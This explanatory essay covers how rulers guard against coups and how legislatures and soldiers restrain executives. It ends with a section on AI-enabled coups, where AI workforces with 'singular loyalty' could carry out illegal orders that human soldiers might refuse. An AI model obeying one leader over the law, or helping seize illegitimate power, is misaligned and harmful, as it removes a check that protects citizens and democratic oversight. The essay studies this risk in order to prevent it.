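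The parts of Iraq's army did not work together well. Its chief of staff later reported that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. In the summer of 2014 the Islamic State overran much of northern Iraq, where the army shared responsibility with two forces under the interior ministry. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki controlled that ministry himself and had built up its forces as a counterweight. In 2010 a police commander had complained that there were so many uniforms that men at checkpoints often did not know whom they were letting through. When the Islamic State advanced, border guards said that the ministry could not even get them food and water.

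A ruler may rationally accept all this because, as De Bruin points out, a coup may mean exile or death for him, while a lost battle rarely does. Saddam lost badly in 1991 and then faced uprisings across the south and the Kurdish north, but Baghdad stayed quiet, with at least two Republican Guard brigades in the area. The measures that kept him safe harmed the soldiers at the front and the civilians behind them.

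Dividing security agencies to prevent coups also harms civilians. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that a dictator has to choose between an apparatus built to stop coups and one built to control the population. To stop coups, he splits it into rival agencies and staffs them from a narrow group. The agencies then hide information from one another, and their officers have few contacts among the people they police. Since they can't tell who is plotting, they arrest and torture far more people. She compares Taiwan, where violence fell after the government unified control of its agencies, with the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, where violence rose as the apparatus became more fragmented. A ruler who relies on rival agencies may therefore learn a good deal about his generals but little about the population.

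### Sudan

Soldiers who resist a coup may stop it or start a war. De Bruin (2016) estimates in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* that about a quarter of civil wars begin when security forces split after a failed coup. Most coup attempts do not lead to war, but she finds in her book that an armed counterweight makes war more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into civil war.

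Sudan is the worst recent example. To suppress rebellions, its dictator, Omar al-Bashir, built up the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation with roots in the militias of the Darfur war. He came to rely on it for protection against his own army. Bolte recounts that in 2019 the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, joined General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan of the regular army in overthrowing Bashir. The RSF had become strong enough to matter to both sides, and it did better by helping the coup than it would have by fighting it.

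Burhan and Hemedti then shared power, and in October 2021 their forces removed the civilian prime minister. Later agreements on a return to civilian rule required the RSF to merge into the army. According to the research institute GIGA, this merger was at the core of the struggle that followed. Burhan formally commanded both forces, so he had the formal authority to absorb one into the other. For Hemedti the merger amounted to dismissal, because his position depended on the independent force he would have lost. He also had his own income from gold, so Burhan could not cut off his funding.

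Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. Matthews, in *Sudan’s Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*, treats it as a failed coup by Hemedti that became a civil war. More than 400 people died in the first 11 days, and the RSF quickly took most of the capital. Etefa (2026), in *The Fall of Khartoum*, compares this to the city's capture in 1885 by another army from the west. The army did not retake Khartoum until March 2025. That October the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, and in November ENACT (2025) still described the RSF as a rival to the army.

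If Sudan had had a single army, Hemedti would have had no force of his own to resist Burhan with, although other officers might still have attempted a coup. A coup that succeeds in a day can install a brutal government, but it usually kills far fewer people than a war between two armies. Counterbalancing makes a successful coup less likely but makes such a war possible. The risk of war is highest when the ruler wants to bring the rival force back under control, because he must then dismiss an agent that he deliberately made able to fight the army.

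### Loyal or able

A ruler can also try to make the commander himself less dangerous. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that rulers have a reason to appoint less competent people. In their model, a vizier must decide whether to defend the ruler against an enemy or betray him. A competent vizier is better at judging the enemy's strength, so he knows when betrayal will benefit him.

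In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of all enemies are strong. A strong enemy would reward a traitor with 10, and a weak one with nothing. A vizier who cannot tell them apart expects 5 from betrayal, so a salary of 5 keeps him loyal. A vizier who can tell them apart will betray the ruler whenever the enemy is strong, unless his salary is 10, twice as much. The ruler still does not want a complete fool, who would waste resources defending against harmless enemies.

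McMahon and Slantchev object that competence here means only the ability to judge an enemy, not to defeat one. If an incompetent vizier also makes defeat more likely, the ruler may not survive to benefit from the money he saves. They advise the ruler to hire the best general available and limit his resources, which also saves money. To reach the strength of 2.2 that was safe against the smaller threat in their model, a general with a competence of 16 needs only 0.14 units of resources, while one with a competence of 2 needs 1.1. The two would be equally effective and loyal, but the second would cost eight times as much.

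This is a good argument against appointing incompetent generals, but it assumes the ruler can limit a general's resources and keep them limited. Uganda's president, Milton Obote, came to fear General Idi Amin and demoted him to reduce his influence. Amin overthrew him in January 1971. Obote might have been safe if he had never let Amin build a following, but taking power away from a general is close to dismissing him and may provoke the same response. A clever commander can also acquire resources the ruler never gave him, such as friends in other units.

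The two models deal with different kinds of disloyalty. Egorov and Sonin's vizier betrays his ruler by letting an enemy win. He needs judgement but no troops to do this, so cutting his budget would not help much. McMahon and Slantchev's general has to fight for power, so a smaller budget works against him. A ruler who fears both would have to limit the general's troops and find another source of information about the enemy.

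### China's missing generals

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has gone further than most rulers in removing commanders. In October 2022 the Communist Party appointed a new Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, with Xi as chairman and six other members. Xi dismissed one of them, the defence minister Li Shangfu, a year later. In November 2024 the authorities suspended another member, Admiral Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work. In October 2025 the party expelled Miao along with He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, and seven other senior officers. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the official in charge of military discipline, on the commission.

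The official reasons were corruption and breaches of discipline, and corruption in the Chinese army is real. But the army's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the chairman's authority over the commission, which is a charge about obedience. Outsiders cannot tell how far Xi was punishing corruption, protecting himself or preparing the army for war, and he may have been doing all three.

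China relies much less on rival armies than Syria or Iraq did. Since 2018, its large paramilitary police force has answered only to the commission that also commands the army. The party controls the army mainly through political officers, party committees and its hold over promotions. McMahon and Slantchev suggest in passing that the army's size may also help, because a very large and complicated army is hard to organise for a coup.

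The purges show that personal ties can be an unreliable guide to loyalty. Miao and He had both served in Fujian, the province where Xi spent much of his early career, and observers had considered them his allies. Zhang Youxia's father had fought alongside Xi's father. If Xi chose these officers for their loyalty, either he misjudged them or they changed once they held high office.

Zhang Youxia and Liu were also among the few senior Chinese officers with combat experience, which they gained in the border conflict with Vietnam. Removing them seems to have traded competence for loyalty. But if officers had been buying their promotions, a purge could eventually make the army more competent, so the Chinese case does not settle the argument that Egorov and Sonin have with their critics.

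Xi has shown that he can dismiss almost any general without visible resistance. It is less clear that the armed forces work as well afterwards, when so many senior posts are empty or newly filled and officers have good reason to avoid telling him bad news. Xi himself has meanwhile become harder to remove. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and few senior officers are now likely to have the standing to oppose him.

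### Why secure democracies do without

De Bruin estimated in 2014 that nearly 80 per cent of leaders in the developing world used a paramilitary counterweight. Long-established democracies often have armed forces besides the army too, such as France's gendarmerie, but their leaders seldom expect these forces to fight the army. In a November 2020 Hamilton College interview, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she attributed the safety of the United States mainly to its officers, who have internalised the norm of staying out of politics.

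Norms are probably only part of the explanation. Elected leaders expect to leave office anyway and usually retire in comfort, so they have less to gain from weakening the army to protect themselves. Legislatures and courts would also ask why a leader needed a private guard. Officers have seen no coup succeed and would not expect colleagues to join one.

LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?*, which covers 150 countries over four decades, links a coup in the previous five years to a rise of about 10 percentage points in the predicted risk of another. Its strongest predictor was military influence in government, though that is close to the outcome being predicted. De Bruin adds that coup-proofing itself weakens the rule of law and the norm of civilian control. A ruler who uses it to stay in power may therefore leave his successors more dependent on it.

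Democracies may avoid these measures because they are already safe, so their safety can't be attributed to avoiding them. India is an exception, having used some of them and stayed under civilian rule. From Jawaharlal Nehru onwards, its leaders expanded police and paramilitary forces under the home ministry, partly to stop the army from gaining the political role that Pakistan's had. Unlike Saddam's guards, which he controlled personally, these forces belong to a ministry that changes hands after elections.

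Who commands the rival force matters even more when the danger is an executive coup, because a president's own guard may also protect him from the lawful winner of an election. De Bruin's statistics don't measure how often this happens, because her book covers attempts to overthrow a sitting leader and excludes leaders who refuse to leave office. She wrote in 2021 that Donald Trump's efforts to remain in power had made her more aware of that limit.

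## Authority and supplies that lapse unless renewed

A legislature can limit a president's hold on the armed forces without creating a rival force. It grants the armed forces legal powers and money for a fixed period, and both run out unless it votes to renew them.

### Who has to act

Most legal authority lasts until someone withdraws it. When Congress gives an American president a permanent power, it can take the power back only by passing another law, which he can veto. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If the power instead expires after a year, the president's supporters have to pass a law to renew it. Either house can let the power lapse by doing nothing, and under the Senate rules of 2025, 41 senators could usually block a vote on renewal.

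An expiry date therefore puts the burden of acting on the agent's supporters instead of the principal. It also forces a decision even when nobody has noticed anything wrong, and the principal can let the agent's authority lapse without accusing it of anything.

Authority that lapses unless renewed restrains an agent only if someone else does the renewing. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end an emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

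### Consent by the year

James II kept a large army in peacetime without Parliament's approval, and lost his throne in 1688. The Bill of Rights of 1689 banned keeping a standing army in the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent, but set no date by which Parliament had to renew that consent.

In March 1689, soldiers at Ipswich whom the new king, William III, had ordered to the Netherlands declared for the deposed James II and marched north. English law gave officers no power to try soldiers by court martial in peacetime. Parliament quickly passed the first Mutiny Act, which let them punish mutiny and desertion, with death if necessary, but only for about seven months. It then renewed the power, usually for a year at a time. A king who tried to rule without Parliament would soon have been unable to lawfully discipline or pay his army.

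Parliament once let the Mutiny Act lapse, from 1698, after a war with France, until 1702, when another was starting. The army survived without it. But in the same period the Commons, against William's wishes, cut the army in England to 7,000 men and made him send home his Dutch guards. He was angry enough to draft a speech announcing that he would leave the country, but he gave way. The votes on money and troop numbers restrained him much more than the lapse of military law did.

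Under the US Constitution, Congress may raise armies, but it may not appropriate money for them for more than two years at a time. The navy has no such limit, probably because ships are much less useful than soldiers for seizing a capital.

Alexander Hamilton defended the rule in *Federalist* No. 26 (1787), one of the essays written to win support for the Constitution. At least every two years, Congress would have to debate whether to keep an army and vote on it in front of the electorate. It could not give the president permanent funds for the army even if it trusted him enough to want to. Hamilton expected the opposition party to attack military spending for its own advantage, which would alert the public. He also argued that people plotting against liberty would need several years to build an army large enough to threaten the country, and would have to get through several votes and at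 least one election without anyone raising the alarm.

The argument works against a slow build-up, but the United States has long had a large permanent army, so a plotter would not need to build one. Government lawyers also narrowed the rule, concluding in opinions of 1904 and 1948 that it did not cover the purchase of weapons. Congress now usually makes procurement money available for three years. The rule still applies to soldiers' pay and daily operations, which Congress funds annually.

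### Britain's deadline

Britain passed annual Acts until the 1950s and has since passed one every five years, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). In the years between, both houses approve an order that continues the law for another year. The ministry defends this compromise in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2026), arguing that annual Acts would be a heavy burden and that Parliament would consider the matter less often without the orders.

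The current law is the Armed Forces Act 2006, which Parliament last renewed through the *Armed Forces Act 2021* (2021). Each continuation order can extend it by up to a year, but not beyond the end of 2026. In July 2025 the defence minister Lord Coaker told the Lords that it would expire on 14 December 2026, as recorded in Hansard's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025).

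On 5 December 2026, nine days before the old law was due to expire, Parliament had still not finished replacing it. The government had introduced a new bill in January that would allow yearly renewals until the end of 2031. The timetable in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) shows that the Commons dealt with the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the Lords considered the Commons' response on 1 December, but it lists no royal assent, the monarch's formal approval. Another order could apparently extend the old law by at most 17 days. The previous renewal was just as close. The Lords were still debating that bill on 14 December 2021, and it became law the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2021).

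If the Armed Forces Act lapsed, members of the forces would still owe allegiance to the King, but commanding officers and courts martial could no longer punish them for disobeying. This is the effect described in the government's explanatory memorandum, which the opposition spokesman Mark Francois read out in the Commons (Hansard, 2025). Ministers tend to make the broader claim that the forces could not legally exist without renewal. British soldiers have no contract of employment, as Mills (2026) explains in *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26*, and the defence ministry treats their allegiance as a duty to obey lawful orders, which the Act provides the means of enforcing. Without the Act, most soldiers would presumably still turn up for work, but a government would have trouble when it ordered them to do something they strongly objected to.

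### Ammunition, fuel and codes

A commander willing to ignore an expired Act still needs ammunition and fuel, so governments can keep these in depots under separate guard and issue units only what they need for training. Units supplied this way may be unready when an enemy attacks. At Pearl Harbor in December 1941, only four of the US Army's 31 anti-aircraft batteries got into action, partly because ammunition was in storage.

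Control of supplies is also slow to take effect. The Wagner company depended on Russia's defence ministry for artillery shells, and its leader, Prigozhin, complained for much of spring 2023 that the ministry wasn't sending enough. But he still had enough supplies to march on Moscow for a day. Cutting off supplies can stop an agent only if his stocks run out before he has finished, so it is more useful against an unauthorised war than against a coup, which may be over in hours.

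Nuclear weapons allow much tighter control, because withholding one small part can make the whole weapon useless. From 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, held America's nuclear weapons. A bomb of that period could not produce a nuclear explosion without its core, so civilians could keep the core and let the military hold the rest of the weapon. On 6 April 1951 Truman approved the transfer of nine nuclear cores to the Air Force. Later in the 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, and the armed forces took custody of complete weapons.

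In late 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off. The solution was the *permissive action link*, a coded lock built into the weapon, which President John F. Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. The lock prevents arming until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. A higher command holds the code and releases it to the unit with the order to fire. A government that distrusts a unit can therefore withhold the code instead of sending someone to recover the bomb.

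The lock has to satisfy two conflicting demands. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. Feaver examined this *always/never* problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of nuclear weapons. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but if an attack destroys the headquarters that holds the code, the weapon won't work even when the proper authority orders its use. Giving the code to more headquarters makes that failure less likely but unauthorized use more likely.

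Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 30 per cent chance of knocking out any one headquarters, and that each headquarters has a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing the code wrongly.

| Headquarters holding the code | Chance that none survives to release it | Chance that at least one releases it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.5% |

Five copies almost solve the first problem but make the second five times worse. This calculation assumes that the headquarters fail independently. If they are all in one city, a single strike could destroy them all, and the extra copies would add risk with little benefit.

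Officers responsible for ensuring that nuclear weapons would always fire when ordered tended to dislike the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied it. American submarines could physically launch their missiles without a code from outside until the 1990s, and in 2007 the BBC reported that British submarines still could. The Royal Navy had resisted such controls in the 1960s, arguing that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. This applied Huntington's bargain to nuclear weapons by relying on officers' professional honour instead of locks.

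Coded locks also protect only against people who lack the code. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and a lock that stops crews from acting without him does not stop him. Expiring permissions for AI systems would raise the same question of who can renew them.

### How American troops were paid in 2025

Congress failed to agree on a budget by 1 October 2025, and funding for much of the government lapsed, including military pay. About 1.3 million active-duty troops had to keep working, and their next pay was due on 15 October. On 11 October Trump told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to use all available funds to pay them. The Pentagon found about $8 billion in unspent research and development money and paid them on time. For the 31 October payday, the administration took more from research, as well as money from procurement and from funds that Congress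 had provided for military housing.

The Pentagon also accepted $130 million from a private donor on the condition that it be spent on service members' pay and benefits. Trump did not name the donor, but the *New York Times* identified him as Timothy Mellon, a billionaire who had given heavily to Trump's election effort. The gift was about $100 per active-duty member. A single payday cost more than $5 billion, so the gift made almost no practical difference.

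The gift also raised a more serious problem of principle, because Congress's control over the army depends on soldiers having no other source of pay, such as Hemedti's gold in Sudan. A gift of $100 a head does not buy an army's loyalty, but a government that can accept it can also accept a larger one. Critics also doubted that the law on gifts to the Pentagon covered ordinary pay, or that the president could spend research money on salaries. Few politicians wanted to be seen trying to stop soldiers' wages, so the administration faced little pressure to prove that its methods were legal.

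Even so, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in late October that the government would be unable to pay the troops by 15 November. The shutdown ended on 12 November, after 43 days, so his prediction was never tested. If he was right, the president could postpone the deadline by about six weeks but not abolish it. Unspent money from earlier years paid for most of the delay, so Congress weakens its own deadline when it gives the Pentagon money that lasts for several years.

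The shutdown is a poor test of whether Congress could restrain a president who was misusing the army, because neither party was trying to restrain his use of it. The dispute was mainly about health insurance subsidies, and both sides wanted the troops paid. The shutdown does show one drawback of expiry dates, which is that politicians can use them as leverage in disputes unrelated to the armed forces.

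### What a deadline still does

Britain's renewals look even less like a real threat to withdraw consent. Francois said the 2025 order might seem a "mere formality" and promised that his party would not oppose it. But he used the debate to question the minister about the coming bill, the prosecution of veterans and the legal position of any British troops sent to Ukraine. Because the government needs the bill, members can also try to add provisions to it. Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports that in October 2026 the Lords voted by 259 to 173 to add a standard for military housing, against the government's wishes. This scrutiny is useful, but it falls far short of deciding whether Britain should have an army.

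Governments must also disclose what they are asking for when they seek renewal. British ministers must ask Parliament to approve the maximum size of each service. The 2026 bill would simplify this to one figure per service, mainly combining regulars and volunteer reserves. The Ministry of Defence says the change would let it use people more flexibly. It would give Parliament less detail to vote on, although the ministry would continue to publish quarterly statistics.

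Once a power has expired, officials have a legal ground for refusing to act. American law makes it a crime to knowingly spend public money that Congress has not appropriated. Prosecutors are not known to have used this law, but a finance officer can cite it when a superior tells him to make an illegal payment. In Britain, disobedience is an offence only if the command was lawful, according to the official commentary on the *Armed Forces Act 2006* (2006). If the Act lapsed, a court martial could not punish anyone for disobeying even a lawful command.

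A date set by law, like a public announcement, helps officers predict one another's behaviour, whereas they may argue for weeks about whether a president has abused his powers. The most important such date in the United States is the end of the president's term, at noon on 20 January, when he loses authority over the armed forces without anyone having to dismiss him. On 12 January 2021, six days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his defeat, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the whole force in writing that Joe Biden would become commander-in-chief on the 20th.

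## Soldiers who refuse orders, and what is lost when AI replaces them

The end of a president's term protects voters only if soldiers then stop obeying him. A president who means to stay in office can order them to close the legislature, arrest his opponents or clear the streets. Good pay, close monitoring and a loyal guard do little to prevent this kind of executive coup, but it may still fail if soldiers don't carry out the orders.

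### Two and a half hours in Seoul

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, although the country was not at war. Yoon complained that the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, was paralysing his government by impeaching officials and cutting his budget. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demanded it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of its 300 members could reach the chamber and vote before soldiers stopped them.

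The Constitutional Court later established what Yoon had ordered, and The Asia Business Daily published its findings in English in *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. Soldiers landed in the Assembly grounds by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon told the army's Special Warfare Command to "break down the door and pull out those inside". The police chief ordered a complete blockade, so some members had to climb over fences and others never got in. The defence minister had the military's counterintelligence commander look for the Speaker and leading politicians so they could be arrested. More troops went to the National Election Commission to inspect its computers, because Yoon suspected electoral fraud.

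*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how officers slowed the special forces' deployment. The helicopters carrying them needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, first at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters arrived at 23:40. The Asia Business Daily puts the delay at 42 minutes. Without it, the special forces would have had about two hours before the Assembly voted, instead of about 80 minutes.

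Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's superior ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building, but Cho told follow-up troops to wait on the far side of the Seogang Bridge. Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, asked whether his men could carry out the order and was told they could hardly get in. Lee later told opposition lawmakers that about 40 of his 200 troops entered the grounds and none reached the main building (The Korea Times, 2024).

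At the counterintelligence command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that seizing the election commission's servers would be unlawful. The soldiers went anyway, but some passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store, The Korea Times reported that month. Troops confiscated phones and photographed the computer system but took no servers. At 01:02 the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

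Hardly any of these officers openly defied the president. In Feaver's terms, they shirked by asking questions, waiting or doing the job badly. Stalling is safer than refusing because an officer who stalls can claim to have been confused if the president wins. Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* describes stalling as a middle course for commanders who had to obey their superiors but didn't want to violate democratic principles.

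On 4 April 2025 all eight justices voted to remove Yoon from office. The Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to "citizens' resistance and the passive performance of duties by military and police forces", and held that this did not make Yoon's conduct any less serious. It did not try to determine how much each contributed, and nobody else can do so with confidence. Crowds blocked the soldiers' way, and an officer who faces a crowd has both a reason and an excuse to stall. The plan was also hasty, and many of the troops did not know what they were there to do.

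The vote would have achieved little if soldiers had ignored it. In 1952 a South Korean president disregarded an Assembly resolution to lift martial law, as ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out. In 2024 the constitution made the vote a clear public signal that the orders had lost their legal basis, and officers acted on it. Lee withdrew his troops before Yoon announced anything.

After the Assembly impeached Yoon, his bodyguards were at first more obedient. They blocked investigators who came to arrest him in early January 2025, and the investigators gave up after several hours. When the investigators returned with a much larger police force on 15 January, most of the guards stood aside.

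Refusal had also failed to stop an earlier part of the scheme. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones over Pyongyang in about October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Soldiers can refuse an order because of its purpose only if they can tell what the purpose is, and a covert flight over an enemy capital looks like ordinary military work. The drone operators therefore had much less reason to question their orders than the soldiers whose commander had sent them to parliament.

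### Medals and prison terms

In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). The Supreme Court has upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his bodyguards to resist arrest (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

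The defence minister received 30 years and the police chief 12 (Korean Law Demystified, *Former President Yoon Suk-yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection*, 2026). In September a court sentenced five commanders to between nine and 18 years (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Kim Hyun-tae, who had led special forces at the Assembly, received 12 years in August (Financial News, *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years*, 2026). Some defendants were acquitted, including two former generals accused of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant (The Korea Herald, *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint*, 2026).

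The cases of people who obeyed some orders and not others are the most useful for judging refusal.

| Official | Response to the orders | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Col. Kim Moon-sang | Refused the helicopters passage three times | Medal |
| Lt. Col. Kim Hyung-ki | Stalled when told to drag out lawmakers | Medal |
| Col. Cho Sung-hyun | Sent troops, then held others short of the bridge | Medal, then indictment |
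| Hong Jang-won, deputy intelligence chief | Did not help to arrest politicians | Indictment |
| Lt. Gen. Kwak Jong-keun | Sent special forces, but says he did not carry out the order to remove lawmakers | 9 years |
| Cho Ji-ho, police chief | Blockaded the Assembly, but did not arrest lawmakers | 12 years |

Colonel Cho became a national hero for his actions at Seogang Bridge, and one special counsel decided not to charge him, but a second charged him in August 2026. *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that prosecutors accuse him of having his men bring batons and blank ammunition, moving them towards the Assembly although he knew there was no terrorist threat, and not pulling them back at once when he heard the order to remove members. His defence is that he took the deployment for an unannounced drill and then deliberately held back. Both accounts could be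 largely accurate, since the record of an officer who stalls can also look like slow obedience.

South Korean law gave these officers little guidance, because it requires soldiers to obey a superior's official orders. According to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), the defence ministry was considering a new procedure in June 2026. A soldier would first object, someone would then assess whether the order was lawful, and the soldier could refuse it in certain cases. This would protect honest objectors, but it would also take time, and the events of 3 December were over in an evening.

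### Two commanders in Brasília

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election on 30 October 2022. In December he and the heads of the armed services discussed a draft decree that would have used emergency powers to overturn the result. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior of the air force later testified that they had refused to take part. Baptista Junior also testified that the head of the navy, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered Bolsonaro his forces, which Garnier denied. Bolsonaro never issued the decree, and his opponent took office on 1 January 2023. In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and Garnier by four votes to one, and sentenced Bolsonaro to just over 27 years and Garnier to 24.

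Brazil's commanders refused before any soldier below them had to choose. That is the safer way to get through such a crisis, because no units confronted one another or a crowd. But it depended on very few people. Bolsonaro had appointed all three service chiefs himself, and one of them apparently sided with him. He could also have lawfully dismissed Freire Gomes, the head of the army. He may have held back because doing so weeks before the handover would have revealed his plans, and because a successor would have needed the other generals' support. American officials had also spent months warning Brazil's officers against a coup, so respect for the constitution may not have been the commanders' only motive.

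### When armies fire on crowds

Political scientists have compared many more cases, mostly of mass protest. *Staying Quartered* (2014), by David Pion-Berlin, Diego Esparza and Kevin Grisham, examines why some armies obeyed and others stayed in barracks when embattled governments turned to them for help during civilian uprisings since 2000. It explains standing aside, the behavior Paine modelled, largely by the army's own interests, such as how the government has treated it and how repression would affect officers' careers.

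In *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016), Holger Albrecht and Dorothy Ohl treat commanders and the soldiers beneath them as separate decision-makers, each of whom can leave, turn against the regime or stay loyal, and they apply this to the Arab uprisings of 2011. In Bahrain the security forces stayed loyal and crushed the protests. In Yemen a powerful general went over to the opposition with his division. In Syria many soldiers deserted one by one while most of the high command stayed with the president, and the country fell into civil war. "The army refused" can therefore describe very different events, some of them disastrous.

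Both studies compare a modest number of cases, and researchers can seldom assess an officer's motives until the uprising is over, when he has a strong incentive to present them favorably. Both studies also include only crises that happened. A president who expects his soldiers to refuse an order may never give it, so the prospect of refusal probably prevents more than these cases show.

Soldiers have often obeyed orders to fire on civilians. In May 1980 South Korean paratroopers killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju, under the military rule of Chun Doo-hwan. In 1996 a court convicted Chun over the killings and his 1979 coup, though he later received a pardon (CNN (2026)). The South Korean officers of 2024 had grown up knowing about both the killings and the conviction. In Bolivia in October 2003 the army killed dozens of protesters, but the president still had to flee,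 and in 2011 a court sentenced five former commanders to prison. Prosecutions like these give officers a selfish reason to refuse similar orders.

In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against demonstrators. His superiors removed and later imprisoned him. The 38th Army marched under other officers, and on the night of 3 June it was among the units that shot their way into the city. Xu had refused about two weeks before the assault, which gave the leadership time to replace him and bring in soldiers from distant provinces. In South Korea in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol had only about two and a half hours between declaring martial law and the National Assembly's vote to lift it.

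### An army that cannot refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and clerks, and each of those people could refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems built to obey him would no longer need anyone's consent. They call it *singular loyalty* when an AI workforce puts obedience to one leader or a small group above law and office. Their argument concerns machines that can do a soldier's whole job but doesn't require a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Yoon's plan for the Assembly needed only several hundred reliable troops.

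They do not expect armed forces to choose such a system openly. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The president points out that he is commander-in-chief and that an army ought to obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Each step looks reasonable, but the resulting force will carry out some illegal orders. Replacing people with AI would also matter in civilian offices, especially those meant to restrain the executive, such as election commissions. When soldiers came for the servers of South Korea's election commission, both the soldiers and the commission's staff were human.

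Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting to seize power. They argue that states serve people partly because citizens vote and partly because states need people's labour. For example, a regime that depends on human soldiers and police has to keep enough of them willing to obey. If a government automates those jobs only to save money or lives, it still loses that constraint, even though nobody intended it. An honest president might build an automated force that a dishonest successor then inherits.

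Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, and it would be wrong to compare AI with an army of officers like Colonel Kim. Paratroopers fired on civilians in Gwangju. Soldiers obey because they are frightened, angry, badly informed or worried about their pensions, and a machine would have none of these reasons. But it would also lack some of their reasons to refuse, such as fear of prison or the sight of a cousin in the crowd. Whether it refused would depend on how its developers had built it, so they would have to design refusal in advance.

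Automation can also make it less likely that any unit refuses an order, because many machines may run copies of the same system. Suppose a plot needs ten units, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 65 per cent. If all ten run the same AI system and receive the same order, they will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance of any refusal falls to about 10 per cent. Soldiers watch one another, so their decisions are not fully independent, but they are unlikely to be as uniform as copies.

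### Law above orders

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their principals order them to break it. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to a principal but indifferent to the law. They argue that the law should place duties on AI agents, without necessarily treating them as legal persons, just as it places duties on human officials, who may go to prison for committing a crime for their boss. They consider law-following design most urgent for AI agents that exercise government power. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought also recommend law-following design, along with a rule that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

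Leading AI companies have published partly similar rules. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude never to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and applies the rule to its own requests too. In the late-2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive, with its own rules at the top. Those rules require the models to comply with applicable law, and they exclude uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and undermining people's participation in civic life.

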